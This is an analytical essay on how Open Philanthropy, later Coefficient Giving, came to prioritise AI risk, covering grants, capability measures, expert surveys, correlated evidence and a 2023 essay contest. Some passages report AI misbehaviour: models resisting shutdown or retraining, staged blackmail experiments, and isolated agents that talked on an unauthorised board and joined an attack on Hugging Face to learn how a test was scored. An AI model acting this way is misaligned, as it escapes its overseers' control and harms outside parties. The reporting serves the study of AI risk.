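Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, gave the collapse of FTX as one reason the staff wanted to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. FTX's Future Fund had been a large donor to the same causes, and Open Philanthropy had expected it to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Without it, the staff's estimate of future money for the field fell by more than half. They assumed that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total spent, so halving the total doubles the value of the next dollar. This was a good reason for Open Philanthropy to give more, but it did not depend on anything learned about AI since 2016.

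The fall in Open Philanthropy's assets also favoured spending on catastrophic risks. With less money, the staff had to raise the standard for grants. They thought their health grants were mostly about equally good, so a slightly higher standard would exclude many of them. Grants against catastrophic risk varied much more in quality, and the best were so far above the standard that raising it hardly affected them.

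The remaining reason did involve AI. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, AI risk attracted far more public attention, but still little money from other philanthropists. Berger thought that new legislation, international summits and government AI safety institutes had made the cause more tractable. He also considered it more important, because rapid progress led him to expect AI to change the world more. Some of his colleagues had already thought such progress was likely, so it gave them less reason to change their minds.

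The political part of this case soon weakened. In March 2025 Berger reported that California's governor had vetoed a safety bill, that the Senate's much-discussed work on AI had produced no meaningful legislation, and that an organised lobby against safety regulation had emerged. He hadn't predicted such strong opposition, and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overreaching.

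Technical safety research had become more promising over the same period. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to it in 2024, which Berger later considered too little. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointing results from earlier technical grants, and said staff had been slow to see how better AI was changing what research could achieve. To catch up, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in 21 research areas and expected to spend at least $40 million within months. A later count put its technical safety giving in 2024 at $46 million. This rose to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

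Karnofsky predicted in 2017 that safety research would become easier as powerful AI got closer, and Open Philanthropy's experience supports this. Researchers can now test predictions about misbehaviour on real systems. The disappointing early grants also support his 2016 doubts about whether there was useful work to do so far in advance.

In March 2026 Berger still thought AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because he wanted some staff to work on creating organisations that could use more money later. Within months, Coefficient Giving was on track to almost triple its AI giving. The head of its AI and biosecurity grants gave two reasons for the increase. Transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and new donors might soon bring much more money, so organisations needed to start growing at once to use it well.

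The second reason has little to do with whether AI is dangerous, since Coefficient Giving was also significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. The two reasons are connected, though, because Berger expected the AI boom to produce the new philanthropists. Rapid progress makes the danger look closer and makes some people rich enough to pay for work on it, so nobody can say exactly how much of the latest increase is a response to evidence.

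Coefficient Giving has also become much quicker to decide on grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. In 2026 the funder approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It took 12 days from first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve an initial $10 million for an institute he is setting up. By contrast, in 2016 Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research before the staff gave it $500,000. Faster decisions make sense if only a few years are left, but they leave less time to notice mistakes. The funder accepts this mainly because of its own view of timelines.

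### From image labels to hours of work

In 2016 Karnofsky's evidence of progress consisted of separate results in image labelling, speech recognition and games, mostly from systems that could each do only one thing. Researchers can now compare very different models on the same scale.

METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the model's 50% time horizon. It was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024.

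These numbers are imprecise. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. It could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the best models now complete nearly all of them. A model with a 12-hour horizon also fails half of the 12-hour tasks, and most jobs are less clearly defined than tasks that a researcher can specify and score in advance.

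Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is broader and depends less on software tasks. It combines scores from many tests into one number, which rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored in September 2026. That month, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. However, a 14-point gain doesn't translate directly into jobs done or discoveries made. Epoch AI also gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, though anyone can check its scores against the published test results.

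Both measures add support for Karnofsky's 2016 suggestion that a few general methods might achieve a lot, and for Ajeya Cotra's decision in 2022 to move her median date earlier, to about 2040. Neither establishes when transformative AI will arrive. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and a working year is 2,000 hours, seven more doublings would bring the horizon to about a year. That would happen around the end of 2029 at the slower pace of one doubling every 196 days, and by early 2036 at one every 17 months. But a system that completes half of all year-long software projects might still be unable to do everything human scientists do, and the trend may not last.

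In the 2025 letter, Berger recalled that he had at first doubted AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He had half expected progress to slow down each year, but it hadn't. He wrote that people who expected AI to arrive soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and that he now saw continued rapid progress as the default. He added in a footnote that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far is exactly how bubbles form.

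### Evidence about danger

Faster progress is weak evidence about whether people will keep control of AI. In 2025, Berger listed some evidence on that question, including signs that leading models sometimes acted strategically to avoid being shut down or retrained. He called the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

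This incident is stronger evidence than the staged blackmail and shutdown experiments of 2025, because the agents attacked a real company that nobody had told them to attack. It supports Joe Carlsmith's premise that deployed systems may seek access and resources in unintended ways. It is weaker evidence for his later premises, since the agents were trying to do well on a test and showed no sign of wanting lasting power. OpenAI had also given them hacking tasks, which made this kind of failure more likely than in ordinary use.

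### What the surveys say now

The survey that Karnofsky used most in 2016 had 29 relevant respondents. AI Impacts has since run three much larger ones. It asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when machines would be able to do every occupation. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) and the latest in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

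| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2140 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, so the researchers were probably reacting to the same progress that impressed everyone else. Their new forecasts are therefore better evidence of the field's surprise than of how soon such AI will arrive.

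The gap between the last two columns is harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the researchers expected machines to reach the second milestone, every occupation, 69 years after the first. At least one set of answers must be badly wrong, and nobody knows which.

In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Still, concern about the worst outcomes has spread far beyond the circle that persuaded Karnofsky.

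The dates in the latest large survey are no earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

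Experts and superforecasters therefore nearly agree, but both are far from Coefficient Giving, whose head of AI grants thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Part of the gap comes from the definition, and part may come from experts and superforecasters being too cautious. Berger noted that new models had reached test scores much faster than most of either group predicted, and that the experts had been less inaccurate than the superforecasters. The institute itself wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

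Forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise may still be right about when general AI will arrive, since a model can excel at tests long before it can replace a professional. But the record makes the superforecasters' timelines less credible. It matters less for their low estimate of the risk of an AI takeover by 2070, which was not based on doubts about timelines.

### The 2016 estimate, ten years on

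Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 still fits the evidence, most of which now supports a higher figure. If the panel's answers imply a 40% chance of general AI by 2050, and that chance grows evenly from 2026, it reaches about 17% by 2036. AI Impacts' respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task, which gives about 28% by 2036 on a straight line. Their answers about every occupation were the most cautious, with a 10% chance by 2037. These milestones are probably harder to reach than transformative AI, so the chances for transformative AI should be higher.

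Half of the 20 years in Karnofsky's forecast have passed, and no system clearly meets his definition of transformative AI, which counts slightly against the forecast. Someone who thought in 2016 that the chance was exactly 10%, spread evenly over the 20 years, would now give about 5% to the remaining years if they had learned nothing else. To return to 10%, they would need evidence about twice as likely to appear if transformative AI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. The progress of the past ten years easily meets that standard. To reach Karnofsky's current figure of above 50%, they would need evidence about 19 times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and Coefficient Giving disagree about whether the progress is evidence that strong.

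In his 2025 review, Berger called Karnofsky's 2016 view "very prescient". That description fits Karnofsky's claim that AI was among the most unpredictable and potentially world-changing areas of science. It is harder to apply to his 10% estimate, because an estimate that low is hard to prove right.

### New people, a new name and a new explanation

Most of this growth happened after Karnofsky stopped running Open Philanthropy. He took leave on 8 March 2023 to work on safety standards that could keep companies from deploying dangerous AI systems. Since 2018, he and his colleagues had been discussing how the organisation could manage without him. Berger became sole chief executive in 2023, and Karnofsky left for good in April 2024.

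After he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that safety work had become much more concrete, and listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on. He thought only a company at the frontier of AI could reduce risk in some ways, such as by finding safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. This is close to his reasoning for the OpenAI grant, and the same objection applies, that a safety-minded laboratory still adds to the race. He answered that many competitors do not believe in the risks and would be glad to see Anthropic withdraw. That is plausible, but his family's stake in Anthropic gives him a reason to believe it. He also thought humanity was handling AI about as badly as possible, but gave roughly even odds that things would go well.

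Cotra, Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, who wrote most of the 2020 and 2021 reports, left in 2025. Most of the people who made the largest commitments had therefore not investigated the case for them, although Luke Muehlhauser, who had reviewed the evidence on timelines for Karnofsky, was still recommending grants. Berger wrote in March 2026 that rebuilding a research team on AI was a possible priority for the year.

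Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025 mainly because it wanted to advise many donors. Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders had planned, and other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025. Berger had already warned that how the organisation divided money between causes no longer simply reflected what its leaders would choose, because each donor has their own preferences. A rising AI budget is therefore weaker evidence of the staff's opinions than it was in 2016.

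The funder has also changed how it explains the cause. It wrote on an older version of its AI programme page that machines might outperform people in most intellectual work in "the coming decades", and warned that confident forecasts were difficult or impossible. By spring 2025 it called this plausible "within a decade or two". In 2023 the staff renamed their longtermist portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", because they thought AI and pandemics were not only long-term dangers.

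When Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, it justified its AI work with an economic argument. Companies that advance AI collect the rewards at once, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. Companies therefore spend too little on safety, and philanthropy can make up some of the difference. The argument doesn't depend on a date for transformative AI or on the value of future generations, and the head of the AI grants says most of the work would be worth doing even if timelines are long. But the same argument applies to any technology whose makers can leave the risks to others. Coefficient Giving still needs evidence that AI's risks are large to explain why AI should get a third of the budget, and for that it relies on the forecasts, the experiments and the judgement of its staff.

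## How independent were the lines of evidence?

Coefficient Giving's case for prioritizing AI risk now draws on six kinds of evidence, which accumulated over more than a decade. Karnofsky had only some of that evidence when he announced the priority in May 2016.

| Line of evidence | When it arrived | Who produced it | Before or after the 2016 decision | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 2013 to 2016, with larger surveys since | Müller and Bostrom; Russell and other AI researchers; AI Impacts | Both | Removed Karnofsky's main reason for dismissing the risk and gave some support to the 10% estimate |
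| Capability progress | 2010 to 2016, and ever since | AI companies and universities | Both | Made it plausible that a few general methods would be enough; later helped to justify much larger budgets |
| Advisors' judgement | 2015 and 2016 | Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and three other researchers | Before | Supplied the 10% estimate |
| Timeline reports | 2020 and 2021 | Cotra and Davidson | After | Let outsiders check the forecast; Karnofsky's figure for 2036 hardly moved |
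| Growth history | 2020 and 2021 | Roodman and Davidson | After | Weakened the objection that economies never change so fast |
| Power-seeking argument | Informal versions by 2012; six-step version in 2021 | Yudkowsky and Bostrom, then Carlsmith | Both | Described the danger that Karnofsky accepted by early 2015; later put a number on it |

The six lines of evidence in the table support more than one claim. Only the power-seeking argument and the agreement of researchers such as Russell bear on whether people might lose control of AI. The rest mostly concern when transformative AI might arrive.

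### How much agreement is worth when errors overlap

In this section, two lines of evidence are independent if whatever makes one misleading would not also make the other misleading. Two thermometers can agree because both are accurate, or because the same factory printed both scales in the wrong place. In the second case, a third thermometer from that factory would not expose the mistake.

Suppose that n lines of evidence support the same claim equally strongly, and that the errors of every pair have the same correlation, r. Then:

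Combined log-likelihood ratio = n × l / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The logarithms of these ratios can be added together for independent pieces of evidence, and l is the logarithm for one line alone. The formula gives n × l when r is 0, so every line counts in full, and l when r is 1, so all the lines together count as one. It is exact only under simple assumptions, such as errors that follow a bell curve, but it shows how quickly agreement loses value as r rises.

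In a hypothetical example, someone first gives a claim a 5% chance, then finds three lines of evidence that each favour it by 3 to 1.

1. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19.
2. If r is 0, the three lines multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. The odds become 27 to 19, a chance of about 59%.
3. If r is 0.5, the three lines are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5 independent lines. They multiply the odds by about 5.2, and the chance becomes about 21%.
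4. If r is 1, they multiply the odds by 3, and the chance becomes about 14%.

The three lines would look the same on the page in every case. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help much, because the total can never exceed that of 1/r independent lines. With r at 0.5, the limit is two lines, or about 32%, however many lines are added. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) describes a similar levelling-off in science, where successes that share a model or a shortcut add less and less evidence.

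Evidence from outside the group therefore adds much more than another report from inside it. In the example with r at 0.5, a fourth line with the same correlation raises the chance from about 21% to 23%, while an equally strong line that is independent of the others raises it to about 45%.

Kamitani and Shirakawa also point out that processing data can't add information about what they describe. Karnofsky's 2021 table of forecasting methods was useful because it made the case easier to criticise, but it added no evidence to the reports it summarised.

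People can correct for overlap if they know where it is. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues argue in *Tell Me Why* (2025) that explanations are worth having in addition to forecasts because they help reveal this overlap. Suppose two analysts both start at 5%, study some evidence and announce 14%. A listener who also started at 5% should move to about 32% if the analysts studied different evidence, but only to 14% if they read the same paper. The listener can't tell which is the case from the forecasts alone, but could from the analysts' reasons.

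In 2016 outsiders heard the advisors' odds and a general description of their reasons, but not the list of core problems, so they could not work out how much the advisors' view overlapped with the survey. Karnofsky thought that many other researchers might be having similar discussions and that these might have informed some of the survey answers. Overlap is much easier to trace in the later reports. Davidson, for example, explained that he took his figures for computing from Cotra.

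### What the lines had in common

Nobody can measure r for the evidence about AI risk, but it is possible to trace which people, figures and gaps recur.

Amodei joined the 2011 call with Tallinn, commented on the 2012 draft, reviewed parts of the 2015 cause report, worked on the list of core problems in 2016, and took part in the discussions that led to Cotra's model. Nick Beckstead also commented on the 2012 draft, helped to decide the first AI grant, and guided Davidson's work on priors. Neither man necessarily imposed his opinion. Amodei argued the sceptical side in 2011, and in 2016 he was one of the advisors who, as a group, doubted MIRI's research. But if he was wrong in 2016 about how far existing methods could go, Cotra's model could easily contain the same mistake, because it estimates how much computing those methods would need.

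People can also share a way of thinking without sharing a source. Writing for Open Philanthropy in 2016, Karnofsky recalled suspecting that he and the effective altruists he knew gave too much weight to arguments "expressed in a particular kind of language". He enjoyed their attempts to reason explicitly, but worried that this was a weakness. By then he regarded the community as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural peer group, and valued its members as critics as well as collaborators, though he still wanted criticism from people who questioned the whole premise of doing as much good as possible. But critics who share most of a group's assumptions are better placed to find an error in a calculation than to notice that the whole approach is mistaken.

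Open Philanthropy's staff wrote most of the 2020 and 2021 reports after the organization had committed tens of millions of dollars to reducing AI risk. A researcher who concluded that transformative AI was centuries away would have been telling their employer that its plans were badly timed. All the staff reports were subject to this pressure, whatever their method.

Some figures, such as Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, also appeared in several places, so an error in one of them would shift several results in the same direction. The shift might not be large, though. At the rates in the simplified version of Cotra's model, a tenfold increase in the computing a training run needs delays the date it becomes affordable by less than three years.

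The most serious overlap may be that sceptics were underrepresented in all three samples. Most of the leading researchers whom Müller and Bostrom approached did not reply, a few probable sceptics declined to talk to Karnofsky's staff, and the list of core problems was unlikely to attract people who thought transformative AI was far off. The samples could therefore be wrong in the same way even if none had influenced the others.

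Suppose half of all researchers worry about AI, and 60% of the worried ones answer surveys about it but only 20% of the others do. About 75% of respondents would be worried in each of three separate surveys, and the agreement would look like confirmation even though the true figure was 50%.

Karnofsky wrote that, ideally, leading researchers from a diverse set of AI fields would discuss the question at great length, perhaps using the Delphi method, in which experts give forecasts, see one another's reasons and then revise. He thought it might take years, or be impossible, to get such people to spend the time.

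### Reasons to count the lines separately

The reports used methods that could fail for different reasons. If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power was badly wrong, Davidson's forecast would lose its computing component, but the rest would still give about 5% by 2036. Cotra's estimate of the cost of training would be unaffected if Roodman's growth curve was meaningless.

The results also differed too much for one opinion to have determined them all. Cotra's method gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by the 2050s, while Davidson's gave 13% for AGI by 2060. Staff who only wanted to justify the budget would have had little reason to publish the lower figure. A shared bias is still possible, because it could have raised both estimates by the same factor. But the difference is evidence against the extreme case, in which the reports together count as one line of evidence.

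Several lines of evidence could also have counted against prioritizing AI risk, and Karnofsky had named results that would have changed his mind in 2016. Open Philanthropy also sought outside estimates of the risk and published some that were far below Carlsmith's. A funder that only wanted reassurance would not have done this, although the people asking for criticism also decided how much weight to give it.

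Events since 2020 support the timing claim more strongly than any of the staff's reports could. Models improved much faster than most forecasters expected, including many with no connection to effective altruism. In the invented example, this evidence is closer to the independent fourth line that raised the chance to 45% than to another report from the same office.

Even this evidence is not fully independent. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Amodei had co-founded Anthropic, so some of the people who thought rapid progress possible also helped to bring it about. This makes it harder to credit them with foresight alone, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that such systems are possible, because anyone can use the models and see what they do.

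There is less independent evidence that AI might escape human control. Anthropic ran the blackmail experiments, and METR, where Cotra now works, investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the break-in was real, and Hugging Face could notice it without relying on Carlsmith's argument. This kind of evidence could eventually settle questions that more discussion among the same people could not.

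### The 2023 AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy's most direct attempt to hear from outsiders was a prize competition. Its staff wanted to "continually test our arguments about AI", as Schukraft (2022) wrote in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The contest followed a larger one that the FTX Future Fund had planned before the fund shut down.

The rules that Open Philanthropy (2023) published offered $225,000 for six essays and barred its own employees from entering. Each entrant had to answer one of two questions:

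- What is the probability that someone will develop AGI by January 1, 2043?
- If someone develops AGI by 2070, what is the probability that humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe because it loses control of such a system?

The organisers used AGI to mean something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees from both its global health and longtermist sides. Before the contest, their answers to the first question ranged from about 10% to 45%, and their answers to the second from about 5% to 50%. Two-thirds of an essay's mark depended on how much it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

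The panel that judged the essays disagreed a great deal, but it seems to have included nobody with the view of the superforecasters who examined Carlsmith's argument. Their median estimate of the risk by 2070 was 1%, and they gave at least a 42% chance that people could build the systems he described. Their risk if such systems arrived would therefore be at most about 2.4%, half the lowest figure on the panel. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ and dividing one median by another gives only an approximation.

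According to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the contest drew 135 submissions. These were the winners:

| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
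| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance, by default, of hiding bad goals behind good behaviour in training |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable cases from the past can give a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably not a threat to humanity's existence |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Allowing for uncertainty about each step lowers the estimate of the risk |

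Among the winning essays, only the one on markets addressed the question about timing. Ted Sanders, another entrant, found this a bit disappointing for everyone who had written about timing. The contest therefore mainly tested the belief that AI is dangerous, although the estimate of when advanced AI might arrive had done more to raise AI risk among Open Philanthropy's priorities.

The staff also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which they called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview" and had not commissioned or funded beforehand. In December 2022 they recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's later research. The grants do not seem to have made the institute agree with them, since its 2026 panel still forecast AGI much later than Coefficient Giving's head of AI grants did.

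In the comments, Chris Leong asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that its employees did not all hold the same view, and that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He gave no figures. He also said it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges.

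The panel may have found the arguments weak. But the same thing happened with the superforecasters, whose estimate was lower than Carlsmith's and moved him only somewhat. In both cases outsiders were paid to disagree, and insiders decided how much weight to give the disagreement. The insiders may have been right. Events have favoured them over most superforecasters on timing, but nothing yet shows whose judgement of the danger was better.

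Readers disagreed most about the essay on markets. Its argument is that people who expect either great wealth or extinction have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. Rates had not risen enough to suggest that investors expected it. This would have been a valuable line of evidence, because most investors are outside the effective altruism community and lose their own money if they are wrong.

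Daniel Eth thought it was already obvious that markets did not expect AGI, since few people outside some small communities and laboratories took the idea seriously. Matthew Barnett doubted that interest rates would necessarily rise, because investors excited by AI might lend more money and push rates down. Sanders answered that investors' beliefs were still evidence, though they might well be mistaken. But if investors had never considered transformative AI, their lack of interest was weak evidence about whether it was coming, which was the same problem Karnofsky had faced in 2012.

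Ignoring dependence between lines of evidence makes the support look too strong. Jaime Sevilla objected to a different problem in Bates's essay, which he said treated predictions about the separate steps towards catastrophe as independent. Doing so can make a risk look too small. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two steps a 90% chance and another gives each 10%. Their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging their answers to each step first gives 50% for both steps, and multiplying those gives only 25%.

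Two essays that did not win also bear on how much the funder's reports had in common. Matt Beard criticised Davidson's method for assuming that someone thinking in isolation with limited data can learn useful things about future AI. This objection applies in varying degrees to most of the 2020 and 2021 reports, so people who liked the method might undervalue it. Marius Hobbhahn entered his criticism of Cotra's forecast, and that criticism has since proved right about algorithms, but the judges rewarded challenges from people who were less worried than the judges were.

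### Ten people's opinions

Karnofsky's concern about an echo chamber applied to his own staff, and other members of the community later raised the same concern about themselves. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke wrote in October 2022 that few of the people who reported AI timelines had formed an opinion independently. He suspected that they treated one another's dates as separate evidence when everything they knew came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", which could make them too confident and lead groups of friends to converge on similar dates for no good reason. He suggested that people say whose view they had adopted, and that listeners ask.

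One commenter described a rule under which a person with no other evidence multiplies their own odds by those of the person they are listening to. This rule can badly double-count evidence when several people rely on the same source. Someone who starts at 50% and hears ten people say 70% would end up above 99.9%, but if all ten got the figure from one friend, the right answer is still 70%.

Evan Gaensbauer remembered something similar from 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, and their reason was that smart people they trusted said so. When he asked a couple of those people, they had heard it from others or from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the agreement of a dozen people had still been little more evidence than one person's opinion.

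Asking for technical reasons does not entirely solve the problem. A commenter named Emrik argued that the reasons a person hears have already been filtered, and that experts often choose a field because they believe in it. He cited a survey in which 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all philosophers surveyed. People who study AI risk may be similar, since they know the arguments best but many chose the subject because the arguments had already convinced them.

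Geoffrey Miller described the reverse mistake, which he called "anti-deference". If a well-known sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that deep learning cannot lead to AGI, members of the community may become more confident that it can, just because he said it. They may also ignore fields such as evolutionary psychology or the history of technology because few people in those fields belong to their circle. Sceptical evidence would then not lower anyone's estimate.

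Deference can be reasonable. Most people don't have time to study AI forecasting, and relying on someone who has studied it is better than guessing. Clarke thought it could be useful for different groups to do serious work based on different assumptions. Karnofsky had largely followed Clarke's advice six years before Clarke gave it, by naming his advisors and explaining how much he relied on them. But anyone who later quoted 10% by 2036 as Open Philanthropy's estimate without mentioning the advisors would have hidden that reliance.

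The contest's results raised the same worry. Zach Stein-Perlman feared that Open Philanthropy's status would lead people to defer to its choice of winners and add weak essays to their reading lists. Another reader replied that the community would be at fault for this, not the funder, which had asked for criticism and warned people not to treat the winners as its settled taste. Stein-Perlman answered that a prize from Open Philanthropy is normally a reason to read something. If so, the funder's judgement affected which objections people read as well as which arguments they believed.
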